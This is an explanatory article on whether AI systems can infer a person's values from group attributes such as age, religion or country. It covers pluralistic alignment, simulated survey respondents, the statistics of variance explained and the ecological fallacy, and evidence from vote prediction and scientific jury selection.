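# Predicting a person's values from their group: jury selection, simulated respondents and pluralistic alignment

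## Why would an AI system infer a person's values from their group?

Many questions that people ask AI assistants have no single correct answer, and the advice a person would accept depends on their values. An assistant that does not know a user's values can try to infer them from group attributes, which are facts that place a person in a category, such as age band, sex, race, religion, country or party. Suppose an assistant knows that a user is 68, religious and lives in the countryside. The user is writing down wishes for end-of-life care, and asks whether it would be wrong to seek a doctor's help in dying if an illness became incurable. The assistant can set out the positions people hold. It can also infer that an older, religious, rural person probably objects, and shape its reply to fit.

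Americans are divided on this question. *About 6 in 10 Americans don’t have moral objections to medical aid* (Leppert, 2026) reports a survey of 8,937 US adults in which 35% called the practice morally wrong, 34% called it acceptable and 29% said it was not a moral issue. Requests that set one value against another are fairly common. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found this conflict in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

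Medical ethicists have debated predictions similar to the assistant's guess for more than a decade. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. The tool would use large surveys to link treatment preferences with demographic facts, then use a patient's own demographic facts to estimate what that patient would have wanted (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*). Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, list the characteristics involved: age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, location, education, occupation and religious affiliation. All three facts about the 68-year-old are on that list. Rid and Wendler imagined that the estimate could be anything from an aid to discussion to a default that doctors would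 follow unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Developers usually tune an assistant on people's judgements of its answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the variation among people as noise. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this, which differ considerably in what the system must know about its user.

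Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic when its reply covers the whole set. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test questions about health, gives the example of a person who abstains from vaccination, where a complete reply has to cover health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. The 68-year-old would read why some people think assisted death is wrong, why others accept it, and why others see no moral issue in it. A young atheist could receive the same text, because the system needs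 information about which views have real support among the public, but doesn't need to infer anything about this user. However, somebody has to decide which answers belong in the window, and a poor choice results in weak positions being presented as equal to strong ones.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully adopt a given perspective. The model receives a question x and an attribute a, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and its answer M(x, a) should follow from that attribute. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a population can disagree on a question that a moral doctrine may settle. For example, Catholic doctrine prohibits medical help in dying, but Leppert reports that 59% of US Catholics regard it as morally acceptable or as no moral issue. "Answer as the Church teaches" and "answer as a Catholic would" are therefore different instructions,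 and a system that treats them as the same confuses the doctrine with the people who profess it or grew up with it.

If the user names the perspective, steering requires the system to make a claim about that perspective but not about the user. The 68-year-old who asks what the Church teaches may be curious, or may want to argue with a sister. But if the system picks the perspective itself because the user is religious and rural, it assumes that this person thinks as the group is supposed to think.

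Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. A model should be as likely to give each answer as the people in a chosen population are. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the declared group, and where M stands for the model and H for the humans. Among Leppert's respondents who said that religion was very important in their lives, 59% called physician-assisted death morally wrong, 17% called it acceptable and 22% said it was not a moral issue. A model that matched this group would return those answers in about those proportions over many trials. This is useful for simulating a population or for trying out a survey before it goes into the field. It is an odd way to advise anybody. One religious user would hear that the practice is wrong and the next that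 it is acceptable, for no reason connected with either of them. The form rests entirely on a claim about a group, and says nothing about where any one member stands.

Writers disagree about where personalization, which means adapting a system's answers to what it knows or infers about the user, belongs in this scheme. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places it under steerable pluralism, because the developer steers the model towards one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related problem with its own standard of success, because a system can do well at predicting one user's preferences or at representing the disagreement in a population without doing well at the other. Separating the two is more useful when group attributes are involved, because it keeps a claim about many people distinct from a claim about one.

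In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the work on pluralistic alignment sorts people into fixed categories, often demographic ones, and so risks stereotyping them or obscuring their individual differences. They propose building up from what each individual has said instead.

### Four routes by which group attributes enter a system

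The simplest method is demographic prompting, which gives a language model a written persona listing a person's group attributes and asks it to answer as that person would. For the user in the example, the prompt might include "I am 68, I live in the country, and religion is very important to me." A developer can write such lines by hand, fill them in from an account profile, or take them from an existing collection. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes collections of hundreds of thousands to millions of invented people, built from attributes such as age, country, education level, career goals and hobbies. Because the persona is in the prompt, anyone who can see the prompt can see what the system has assumed, but most users cannot see it.

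Group attributes can also enter through training. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, record each rater's attributes, and train the model, or a second model that scores its answers, to reproduce what each group preferred. Group Preference Optimization, a method of this type, aims to fit a model to a group's preferences from a small number of examples. As Wu and Bodhwani explain, the information about the group is then in the model's parameters instead of its prompt. Any flaws in the ratings carry over to the model. If raters never saw an answer that many older rural people would have chosen, training on their ratings can't recover that preference.

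A third possibility is to consult a simulated population in place of people. A silicon sample is a set of survey answers produced by a language model told to answer as people with given attributes; the term comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who add that their approach does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. The researcher prompts the model with a series of personas, treats each reply as one draw from the answers that people of that description would give, and adds the replies up into an estimate for the population. If the groups do not overlap and together cover everybody, the arithmetic is

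P(answer) = Σ P(group) × P(answer | group)

The group shares can come from a census, but the answers within each group come from the model, and the estimate depends on whether those answers are right. A health agency could use such an estimate to judge how people will respond to a leaflet on end-of-life care in a country where no survey has covered the subject. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, built a method for such cases, with groups drawn from public statistics on age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. They state that it is not designed to predict the beliefs of any identifiable person and that its output should not replace surveys.

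A digital twin, unlike a demographic persona, simulates one real person using that person's own earlier answers or interview. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, note that a researcher can combine twins into any group of interest but cannot break a demographic persona down into individuals. Some writers blur this distinction by using "digital twin" loosely for personas made from demographic facts. Earp and colleagues propose a twin in the strict sense for medicine. Their successor to Rid and Wendler's predictor would train a language model on data from or about the individual patient to make what they call a "digital psychological twin".

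The remaining route begins with the user's own wording. The 68-year-old may never have filled in a profile, but may have mentioned a pastor and a two-hour drive to the nearest hospital. A model can pick up such cues and adjust its reply without being told to. Wu and Bodhwani have a similar worry that systems that take in pictures or sound may infer identity or culture from superficial cues, and they want evaluators to separate what a user has stated from what the model has inferred. A model that relies on wording has to guess the user's group from the words, and it could be wrong if, for example, the pastor is the user's brother-in-law. It then has to guess the user's values from the group, and that guess can also be wrong.

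### Why builders use them

An obvious reason is that surveys and long interviews are slow and expensive. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that commercial vendors now sell panels of synthetic respondents on demand; one of them, simile.ai, raised 100 million dollars in February 2026. Surveys and interviews also take effort from participants. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had each participant complete a 57-item questionnaire to obtain a value profile, and some digital twins are based on two-hour interviews. Asking for someone's age, religion and place of residence takes three questions, or none if an account already holds the answers.

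Grouping people can also reduce the data needed to train and test AI systems. Sorensen and colleagues discuss systems that model each member of a panel of raters separately and then combine their verdicts. They concede that estimating every rater's preferences precisely may require a lot of data, and suggest grouping raters by a salient characteristic, such as nationality, as one way to reduce it.

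Group attributes are also available early. An assistant that learns from what a user says has no earlier messages to learn from when it answers the first one, and the question about assisted death may well come first. A profile or a few cues in the wording can at least give the system something to act on.

Developers can also use data that already exists. Social scientists have recorded demographic facts alongside opinions for decades, so a developer can look up how a group answered without running a new survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses one round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents, to analyse 47 questions on values and opinions against 15 socio-demographic variables and country of residence. Jiang and colleagues drew on the World Values Survey, with answers from about 93,000 people in more than 70 countries. These surveys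 also contain each respondent's individual answers, but a new user of an assistant is not among the respondents, and the attributes are the only link between that user and the data.

### The jury comparison and three questions

Trial lawyers in the United States have long faced much the same task. Before a trial, prospective jurors answer questions from the judge or the lawyers in a stage called voir dire. Lawyers can then use peremptory challenges to dismiss a limited number of them without giving a reason. They have to guess which strangers lean towards the other side, often from little more than age, sex, race, occupation and manner. Consultants later tried to improve these guesses with surveys and statistics, a practice called scientific jury selection. Because jurors eventually vote, researchers could check the predictions against their decisions. A lawyer wants to win, whereas an assistant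 should serve its user, but both infer a stranger's leanings from a few visible facts.

That inference raises three separate questions, one of which is whether the predicted group average is right. Aggregate accuracy is how closely predicted averages or answer shares match those of a real group, and it depends on which group the builder has in mind. Pew Research Center's *Views on End-of-Life Medical Treatments* (2013) reports that 42% of people aged 65 to 74 would want to stop treatment in all three of the medical situations it described. Leppert gives figures for people to whom religion is very important. Neither source's figures are specific to religious 68-year-olds in the countryside, and each added attribute leaves fewer respondents from whom to estimate a figure. A correct overall average can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size,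 in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages correctly predicts 50% overall but is badly wrong about both groups.

Individual accuracy is how closely a prediction matches the answer of the particular person it is about. Even a perfect figure for the group does not guarantee it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, the 2024 article in which Earp and colleagues first proposed their twin, says that demographic facts predict healthcare choices "in the aggregate", and that they can be applied to one patient only if she is relevantly like the other members of her categories. The group's figures cannot show whether she is. If 59% of a group objects to assisted death, a system that assumes every member objects will be wrong about the other 41%, and it cannot tell from the attribute alone which members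 those are.

Accuracy may not be enough to justify using the inference. Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor argued that even accurate group statistics fail to respect a patient's autonomy, because they do not rest on the patient's own values and reasons. Funer and Hempeler rank the wishes a patient has expressed above wishes that others infer, partly because an expressed wish is better evidence and partly because expressing it is itself an act of choice. Rid and Wendler at least had in mind patients who can no longer decide, but the 68-year-old can still answer a question. A builder who prefers that the assistant guess therefore has to explain why it should not ask.

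## How much does a group attribute say about one person's values?

Surveys often find that one group's average is higher than another's. How far this helps in guessing about one person depends on how much people vary inside each group. Statisticians measure this by dividing up the variance, which is the average squared distance of people's scores from the overall mean. Suppose a survey scores everyone on how strongly they object to assisted death. A person's distance from the overall mean has two parts: the distance from the overall mean to the mean of the person's group, and the distance from there to the person's own score. If we square each part and average it over everyone, the two add up exactly:

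total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

The between-groups part reflects how far apart the group means are. The rest is within-group variation, the differences among people who share the attribute. The share of variance explained is the between-groups part divided by the total. Jury researchers also apply this measure to verdicts. It is 0% if all the groups have the same mean, and 100% if scores differ only between groups. "Explained" here doesn't imply that the attribute causes anything. The square root of the share is r, the correlation between people's scores and the means of their groups.

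### Two groups that differ by 0.4 standard deviations

If two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.4 apart, each group's mean lies 0.2 from the overall mean. The variance between groups is then 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance within groups is 1. Group membership therefore explains 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the total variance, and the correlation (r) between membership and score is about 0.20.

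A system given only a person's group can guess that the person's score falls on that group's side of the midpoint between the two group means. This guess is right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If we draw one member of each group at random, the member of the group with the higher mean has the higher score in 61% of draws. When the system predicts the score itself, using the group reduces the standard deviation of its errors from 1.02 to 1.00.

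A survey would nevertheless detect this difference easily. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next, is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.045. The gap is nine times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A bigger sample would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't reduce the overlap between the groups, so even with a million respondents the guess about one person would stay at 58%. A "highly significant" group difference is therefore good evidence about a group's average but very weak evidence about any one member.

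The same arithmetic gives the results for other gaps:

| Gap between means, in standard deviations | Variance explained | r | Correct guesses about the side of the midpoint | Member of the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.10 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 0.20 | 58% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 0.37 | 66% | 71% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 0.71 | 84% | 92% |

The share of variance explained can also understate what an attribute reveals about a small group. Suppose 2% of a population belongs to a sect whose members score on average one standard deviation higher on some value than everyone else. Membership explains only about 2% of the variance in the population, because it barely changes the prediction for most people. But 84% of the sect's members score above the non-members' average.

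Several weak attributes can still give a weak prediction when combined. If the attributes are independent of each other, the shares of variance they explain add up. Five that explain 1% each explain 5% together, which gives an r of √0.05, or about 0.22. It would take 25 such attributes to reach an r of 0.5. Real attributes usually overlap, so together they tend to explain less than the sum of their shares. If the older people in a sample are also the more religious ones, age and religion partly explain the same variance, and adding their shares counts it twice. The sum can instead be too low if particular combinations matter, for example if religion affects the views of the young more than those of the old.

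### Correlations between places and correlations between people

Figures for states or countries often suggest much closer links than exist among individuals. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed this with the 1930 US census. Across the 48 states, the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.773. Across individuals, the correlation was only 0.203, almost the same r as in the worked example. About 16% of Black Americans aged ten and over were illiterate, against just under 3% of white Americans, a sixfold difference that reflected worse schooling. Yet anybody who assumed that a Black American could not read would have been wrong about five times out of six.

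For immigration and illiteracy, the correlation even changed sign between individuals and states. Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States (r = 0.118), but states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates (r = −0.526). The two correlations can differ because a state's percentages show how many residents are immigrants and how many are illiterate, but not whether they are the same people. For example, if immigrants mostly settle in states where the native-born read well, the correlation between states can be negative even though immigrants read less well. Inferring a relationship among individuals from a relationship among groups is known as the ecological fallacy.

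Robinson also found that the correlation between race and illiteracy was higher for larger areas, at 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine census divisions. Averaging similarly raises the share of variance that a group attribute explains. Suppose the variance of some value among individuals is 100 units, with 10 between countries and 90 within them, and that towns in the same country do not differ on average. If a researcher averages 100 residents in each town, individual differences mostly cancel out and the 90 units fall to 0.9, while the 10 units between countries remain. Averaging alone has raised the share of variance explained by country from 10% to 92%.

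Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), in *On Nationology*, argue that values cluster around a national centre of gravity. They aggregate World Values Survey respondents into towns and regions, and find that nations then account for most of the variation in values, while ethnic, linguistic and religious groups add almost nothing. The result supports treating nations as cultural units and would be useful for comparing the average Swede with the average Bulgarian. It gives little support to a guess about one Swede, because aggregation removes the differences between individuals.

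### What country explains among individuals

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how much value priorities vary across countries and how much people within a country share them. They used three data sets, each with a different measure of values: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and representative samples totalling 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. Only values concerned with conformity looked like good candidates for values shared within a culture. According to Wightman and colleagues, the paper's position is that values vary much more within countries than between them.

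Country may explain only a small share of the variation in people's values for two reasons. People may disagree widely, but to about the same extent everywhere, in which case neither a national nor a worldwide average predicts an individual's values well. Or nearly everyone may agree. Fischer and Schwartz found the second pattern for values linked to autonomy, relatedness and competence, which people generally rated as important. A system that guesses that a user from Japan cares about their close relationships may well be right, but it would have been about as successful without knowing the country. The fair test of a group attribute is how much it improves on the best guess a system could make without it.

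Personality research offers a rough comparison. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, analysed 30 narrow personality traits in a sample of about 130,000 people from 22 countries. On average, country explained 1.8% of the variance in a trait. Only liberalism passed the study's 5% threshold for a substantial difference. Sex explained between 0% and 8%, and the most for traits such as emotionality and sympathy. Traits are not values, and liberalism may have been the exception because it is the trait closest to a political outlook.

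The influence of country also depends on the questions asked. Wightman and colleagues measured how closely each European respondent's answers matched those of ten language models, then tried to predict this closeness. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variance, depending on the model, which was about as much as 15 socio-demographic variables combined, or more. When they used only 21 questions about abstract personal values, country became much less important for most models. These percentages are shares of the variance in agreement with a language model, not in people's values. Still, the drop suggests that, compared with abstract values, country matters more for opinions on practical and political subjects. Wightman and colleagues note that answers to such questions may reflect a country's political climate and media.

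Combining country with many other attributes narrows the group but doesn't remove the disagreement in it. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built profiles from 11 attributes in the World Values Survey, including country, age, religion, income, education and occupation. About a third of their samples shared a profile with another sample. To train a model only on profiles whose members agreed, they discarded about 9% of the samples because people with identical profiles had given different answers. Disagreement is probably more common than that, since most samples had no matching profile to compare with.

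The effect of an attribute may also differ between countries. According to Wightman and colleagues, Miles and Yeh (2022) found significant differences between countries in how demographic attributes relate to people's values. This at least partly conflicts with Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020), who found that culture makes little or no difference to how age and gender relate to values. If Miles and Yeh are right, a system cannot safely learn how age relates to values in one country and apply it in another. Pooling the data would not solve this. If older people scored 0.4 standard deviations higher than the young on some value in one country and 0.4 lower in another of the same size, the pooled data would show no effect of age, and the system would miss the age difference in both countries.

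### Predicting individual votes in the United States

Voting is a useful test of how well demographic attributes predict an individual's choices, because surveys have recorded both for the same people for decades. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, used the American National Election Studies from 1952 to 2020. For each survey, they fitted a model to 80% of the respondents and tested it on the other 20%, so that it could not score well by memorising people. Given age, gender, race, education and income, the models correctly predicted 63.9% of votes between the two main parties' presidential candidates, and whether someone identified as a Democrat or a Republican 63.4% of the time.

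The gain over an uninformed guess is smaller than these figures suggest. Always guessing the winner is right about half the time in a close two-way election, and more often in a lopsided one. When Kim and Zilinsky added religion, church attendance, marital status, home ownership, region and other attributes, accuracy rose only to 67.4% for votes and 67.2% for party. These figures come from random forests, a method that can detect combinations of attributes, such as being white, male and without a degree. Logistic regression, which in its basic form adds up the separate effects, predicted 64.5% of votes correctly with the original five attributes. Combinations of attributes therefore seem to add little information beyond their separate effects.

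Kim and Zilinsky found no significant trend over nearly 70 years in how accurately demographics predict Americans' votes, although many commentators describe an electorate that has sorted itself by race and education. They suggest that opposing changes may have cancelled out, since between 2012 and 2020 voters seem to have become more divided by education but less divided by race. Their best demographic models still misclassified 34% of voters in 2020. One of their other measures, how well a model ranks voters by their likelihood of choosing one party, did improve, so predictability may not have been completely stable. *Polarized About Not By Race and Gender* (2025) similarly reports that the gaps in voting between men and women and between racial groups have changed little in recent decades, while Americans' attitudes about race and gender have become more polarized than ever.

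### Attributes that predict strongly

Party is an exception to this general weakness. When Kim and Zilinsky gave their models each person's party identification as well as the five demographic attributes, the models correctly predicted at least 90% of votes in most elections from 1996 onwards. Before the 1992 election, accuracy with the same information never exceeded 85%. Adding people's positions on political issues improved accuracy by only another half a percentage point on average.

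Comparing party identification with age or race is slightly unfair, because party identification is itself close to an opinion. People can choose a party for what it stands for and leave it if they change their minds, so asking about someone's party is a way of asking about their political values. Party is therefore a good basis for guessing someone's view on a question that divides the parties, but it may not predict whether they would put honesty before kindness when advising a friend.

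Religious commitment can also be a strong predictor on some moral questions. In Leppert's figures, 35% of all adults called physician-assisted death morally wrong, compared with 59% of the very religious. Knowing that someone is very religious therefore reverses the best guess about their view. Suppose that four in ten adults are very religious. The two percentages then imply that 19% of everyone else calls the practice wrong. Religious commitment would explain about 17% of the variance in this judgement (an r of roughly 0.41), far more than most demographic attributes do. Even so, guessing "wrong" for the very religious and "not wrong" for everyone else would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing "not wrong".

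### Unreliable answers and flattering scores

Some of the error in these predictions comes from the answers themselves. People misread questions, change their minds, or pick more or less at random between "agree" and "strongly agree". Researchers can estimate this inconsistency by asking the same people the same questions again. How often people repeat their own answers, called test-retest consistency, sets a practical limit on prediction, because even a perfect model of someone's settled views can't predict which answer they will pick when they are unsure.

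A numerical survey answer can be treated as a stable part plus random noise. Reliability is the stable part's share of the total variance, and the correlation between two rounds of the same survey estimates it. For a prediction of the stable part, r cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, the maximum r is 0.8, so no predictor of people's stable views can explain more than 64% of the variance in their answers. Noise also weakens the apparent effect of group attributes. If the 0.4 gap in the worked example referred to people's stable views, answers with a reliability of 0.64 would reduce r from 0.20 to 0.16. Demographic predictions are therefore somewhat better than they look, but correcting for noise does not make a weak predictor strong. Noise largely cancels out in a group average, which is another reason why averages are easier to predict than individuals.

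People's own consistency is a less exact ceiling on a model's accuracy when there are only two options. Suppose people repeat their answers 80% of the time, and everyone gives their usual answer with the same probability on each occasion. That probability is about 89%, so a model that knew everyone's usual answer could be right 89% of the time, more often than people repeat their own answers. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency, which would give a model with 60% accuracy a score of 0.75. That sounds better, but the score still includes whatever accuracy the model could have reached by always giving the most popular answer.

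The way in which researchers score near misses can be more misleading. A common measure of closeness is

closeness = 1 − (average error ÷ range of the scale)

If answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, a system that guesses 50 for everyone has an average error of 25, and so a closeness of 0.75, without using any information about the respondents. On a five-point scale with evenly spread answers, always guessing the middle scores 0.70. Real answers often bunch in the middle, which raises this score. If 40% of people choose the middle option, 20% choose each neighbouring option and 10% choose each end, the score is 0.80.

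Zhu and colleagues tested how well several language models predicted people's answers to value questions, and reported both exact matches and a closeness score of this kind. Qwen3-14B gave the person's actual answer 46.2% of the time but scored 83.5 out of 100 for closeness. Most of the other models had similar results, with 45% to 49% exact matches and closeness between 80 and 84. Without knowing how a constant guess would score, we can't tell how much of that closeness reflects any knowledge of the person.

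Wightman and colleagues used a related score that divides the error by the number of answer options instead of the range, so it gives slightly higher scores. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the two they describe as tending to answer at the midpoint. They calculated the score of a model that always chose the midpoint, and concluded that the extremeness of respondents' answers does not explain the core of their findings about groups. The ranking of the models is harder to interpret, because a model that answers near the midpoint can outscore others without sharing anybody's values.

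Correlation guards against this better, since it measures whether the people for whom a system predicts higher scores actually give higher ones. A system that makes the same guess for everyone gets no credit. But correlation doesn't detect a constant error, so a system whose predictions were all exactly 20 points too high would still have an r of 1. Researchers need both measures, and should compare a system's closeness with that of a constant guess. In the worked example, on a scale six standard deviations wide, guessing the overall mean for everybody gives a closeness of about 0.864. Guessing each person's group mean raises it to 0.867.

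## How well did jury consultants predict jurors from their backgrounds?

American trial lawyers can challenge a prospective juror for cause if they have a reason the judge accepts, such as a friendship with one of the parties. Otherwise they depend on their peremptory challenges, or strikes. In Lane County, Oregon, for example, each side gets six strikes for a jury of twelve. So lawyers can only remove the people they fear most and accept whoever is left.

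*The Propriety of Peremptory Challenges for Perceived Personality Traits* (Girvan, Cramer and colleagues, 2013) traces the peremptory strike to English common law. There it served mainly to reassure defendants by letting them reject anyone they distrusted on sight, whether or not that person was biased. Lawyers developed many rules for using it. Girvan heard one lawyer at a seminar advise another to strike anyone with a goatee. In *Scientific Jury Selection*, a review of the book of that name, the practising consultant Giewat (2008) recalls that the famous lawyer Clarence Darrow considered wealthy jurors prone to convict, while Melvin Belli thought married people more forgiving. Scientific jury selection was an alternative to such hunches.

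### From a survey to a strike

Consultants survey other residents of the court's district and assume that the jurors will resemble them. Cleary, in *Scientific Jury Selection*, describes the usual procedure. A researcher phones 200 to 300 randomly chosen people, ideally all eligible for jury duty, and reads them a summary of the case. The researcher then asks about their opinions on the issues, what they have already heard, and background details such as age, religion and occupation.

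The next step is to find out which background facts go with which opinions. Consultants often use multiple regression, which estimates how much each fact adds to the prediction when the others stay the same. In a simple form, with each fact coded as a number, the result looks like this:

predicted attitude = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × education + b₃ × church attendance + …

The weights (b₁, b₂ and so on) come from the survey. They show which combination of background facts goes with the most favourable attitude, and this combination is the profile of the ideal juror. During voir dire, the consultants calculate a rating for each prospective juror from their background and rank them. The lawyer then uses the strikes to remove those with the worst ratings.

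This procedure depends on background predicting attitudes to the case, and on those attitudes predicting votes. The survey can measure only the first link, because it takes place before the trial.

A profile that works in one district may also fail in another. In January 1974 two founders of the method, the sociologist Jay Schulman and the psychologist Richard Christie, were helping to defend leaders of the American Indian Movement in St Paul, Minnesota. In a radio interview, MPR's *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection* (1974), they explained that many people in Minnesota sympathised with Native Americans, but that these sympathisers included conservatives as well as liberals. A defence team that looked only for liberals would have struck some sympathetic jurors.

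The founders did not believe a survey could tell them about a particular juror. In the MPR interview, one of them called it "impossible to go from the group information" about Catholics or Lutherans to the person in the courtroom. The team treated the survey as a starting point. If somebody with a promising background made a bad impression, they tried to work out why. They watched posture and gestures, and took advice from the defendants and a Creek medicine man. Because demographics were only one of the things they used, a verdict in such a trial could not show how well demographics alone predicted jurors, even if nothing besides jury selection had influenced the outcome.

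### The Harrisburg Seven

The method began with the trial of Philip Berrigan and six other opponents of the Vietnam War in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, in 1972. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to destroy draft records and to kidnap Henry Kissinger. According to Cleary, Schulman, Christie and their colleagues volunteered because they supported the defendants and suspected that the government had chosen Harrisburg for its conservatism. They took names at regular intervals from the list of registered voters, interviewed 840 people by telephone and about 240 at length in person, and used the results to help the defence decide which jurors to strike. Schulman and his colleagues described the work the next year in "Recipe for a Jury".

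Polling before the trial suggested that eight in ten registered voters held views unfavourable to the defence. The jury nevertheless deadlocked ten to two in favour of acquittal on the main charges. It convicted only on a minor charge of smuggling letters out of prison.

The ten votes to acquit do not show that the method worked, because no jury chosen in the ordinary way heard the same case. A random jury of twelve from that electorate would have contained, on average, between nine and ten people with unfavourable views of antiwar activists, but those people would not necessarily have voted to convict. In the MPR interview, the founders offered another explanation for the votes to acquit. The government had relied on a paid informer who came across as a fraud, and the jurors had taken seriously the instruction to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt. An unselected jury might have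 split the same way. Two people who favoured conviction had also got through the selection.

Later successes are weak evidence for the same reason. In 1975 a North Carolina jury took little more than an hour to acquit Joan Little, a Black woman whose defence had used the method. The same social scientists had also helped move her trial out of a county with unusually strong racial prejudice, and they thought the move had perhaps mattered more than their work on the jury. Cleary adds that clients who can afford a consultant can usually afford better lawyers too.

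A fairer test has to establish how the people whom the lawyers dismissed would have voted. Zeisel and Diamond (1978) asked dismissed jurors to vote in a shadow jury alongside the real one. Most researchers use an easier method, giving the same case to many people and checking whether background predicts who votes to convict.

### Tests with the same case for everyone

For *The Objective Reality of Evidence and the Utility of Systematic Jury Selection*, Hepburn (1980) interviewed 305 registered voters eligible for jury duty in St Louis County, Missouri. Each read a six-page summary of a real trial. Prosecutors had charged a young Black man with murder after the death of a police officer, and the defence argued that the police had falsified the evidence. Of those interviewed, 37% voted guilty, 50% voted not guilty, and 13% couldn't decide. Hepburn also asked how certain they were, and combined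 the answers with their votes to make a seven-point scale.

Nine background facts, including age, sex, race, education and military service, together explained 8% of the variance in verdicts. This probably overstates how much they explain, because with 305 people, nine sets of random numbers would explain about 3% on average. The standard correction reduces the 8% to about 5%. Only age and military service had a detectable relationship with the verdict on their own.

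Hepburn's figures also show that background can predict jurors' attitudes much better than it predicts their verdicts. Background explained 9% of the variance in attitudes towards the police (r = 0.30), and these attitudes had a correlation of 0.30 with the verdict. If background affected verdicts only through this attitude, a rating based on background would have a correlation of about 0.09 (0.30 × 0.30) with the verdict and explain less than 1% of the variance. Nonwhite respondents, for example, were less favourable towards the police and less punitive, which a consultant would have noticed in a survey, but race had no detectable relationship with the verdict.

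In Penrod (1990), 367 people serving as jurors heard audiotapes, averaging about 25 minutes, of a murder trial, a rape trial, a robbery trial and a civil suit over an accident. Personal characteristics and attitudes together explained between 5% and 16% of the variance in their verdicts, depending on the case. If votes and predictions both split evenly, that corresponds to predicting about 61% to 70% of verdicts correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These figures come from models fitted to the same jurors' verdicts. A consultant would have to build the profile without knowing any juror's verdict, and would probably do worse.

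Penrod's four cases also allowed a test of whether some people tend to convict whatever the case. Cleary reports that jurors' verdicts in one case were only weakly related to their verdicts in the others. A juror profile based on a robbery trial would therefore predict verdicts in a rape trial poorly, even for the same jurors.

Horowitz (1980) compared statistical jury selection with the conventional approach, which relies on the lawyer's judgement. He trained 48 law students as defence lawyers in one approach or the other and assigned each to one of four criminal cases. They questioned prospective jurors, chosen from 69 evening students at the University of Toledo, and tried to keep those most likely to acquit. The jurors then heard the case on tape and gave individual verdicts. The statistical approach did better where background was strongly related to the verdict, and the conventional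 one did better where this relationship was weak or absent. Neither was better overall. A lawyer who buys a survey does not know beforehand which kind of case it will be. The experiment was small, and it tested law students instead of experienced lawyers.

Studies also differ on which background facts matter. Hepburn cites work by Simon (1967) in which ethnicity and education were related to mock verdicts but age was not, the reverse of the pattern in St Louis County. Diamond's review, *Scientific Jury Selection* (1990), concludes that the method has had modest success, but that nobody has found a profile of a good defence or prosecution juror that works across cases. Lieberman's later review, *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection: Still Murky after 30 years* (2011), is more reserved, finding that the method may have some use but that flaws in the existing studies prevent a clear conclusion.

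### The claim that demographics predict 2% of verdicts

Critics of jury consultants sometimes cite a much lower figure than these. Oostinga and Willmott (2017), in *Scientific Jury Selection*, write that demographic factors on their own "accurately predict as little as 2% of trial verdicts". They take this figure from *A Handbook of Jury Research* by Abbott and Batt (1999), but don't say which jurors, cases or background facts it refers to.

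The 2% figure is much more likely to be a share of variance explained than a share of verdicts predicted correctly. The claim can't be literally true, because a lawyer could then assume the opposite of each prediction and be right 98% of the time. If the figure is variance explained, r is about 0.14, and with even splits the predictions would be right about 57% of the time. This is weak, but not far below the lower end of Penrod's results.

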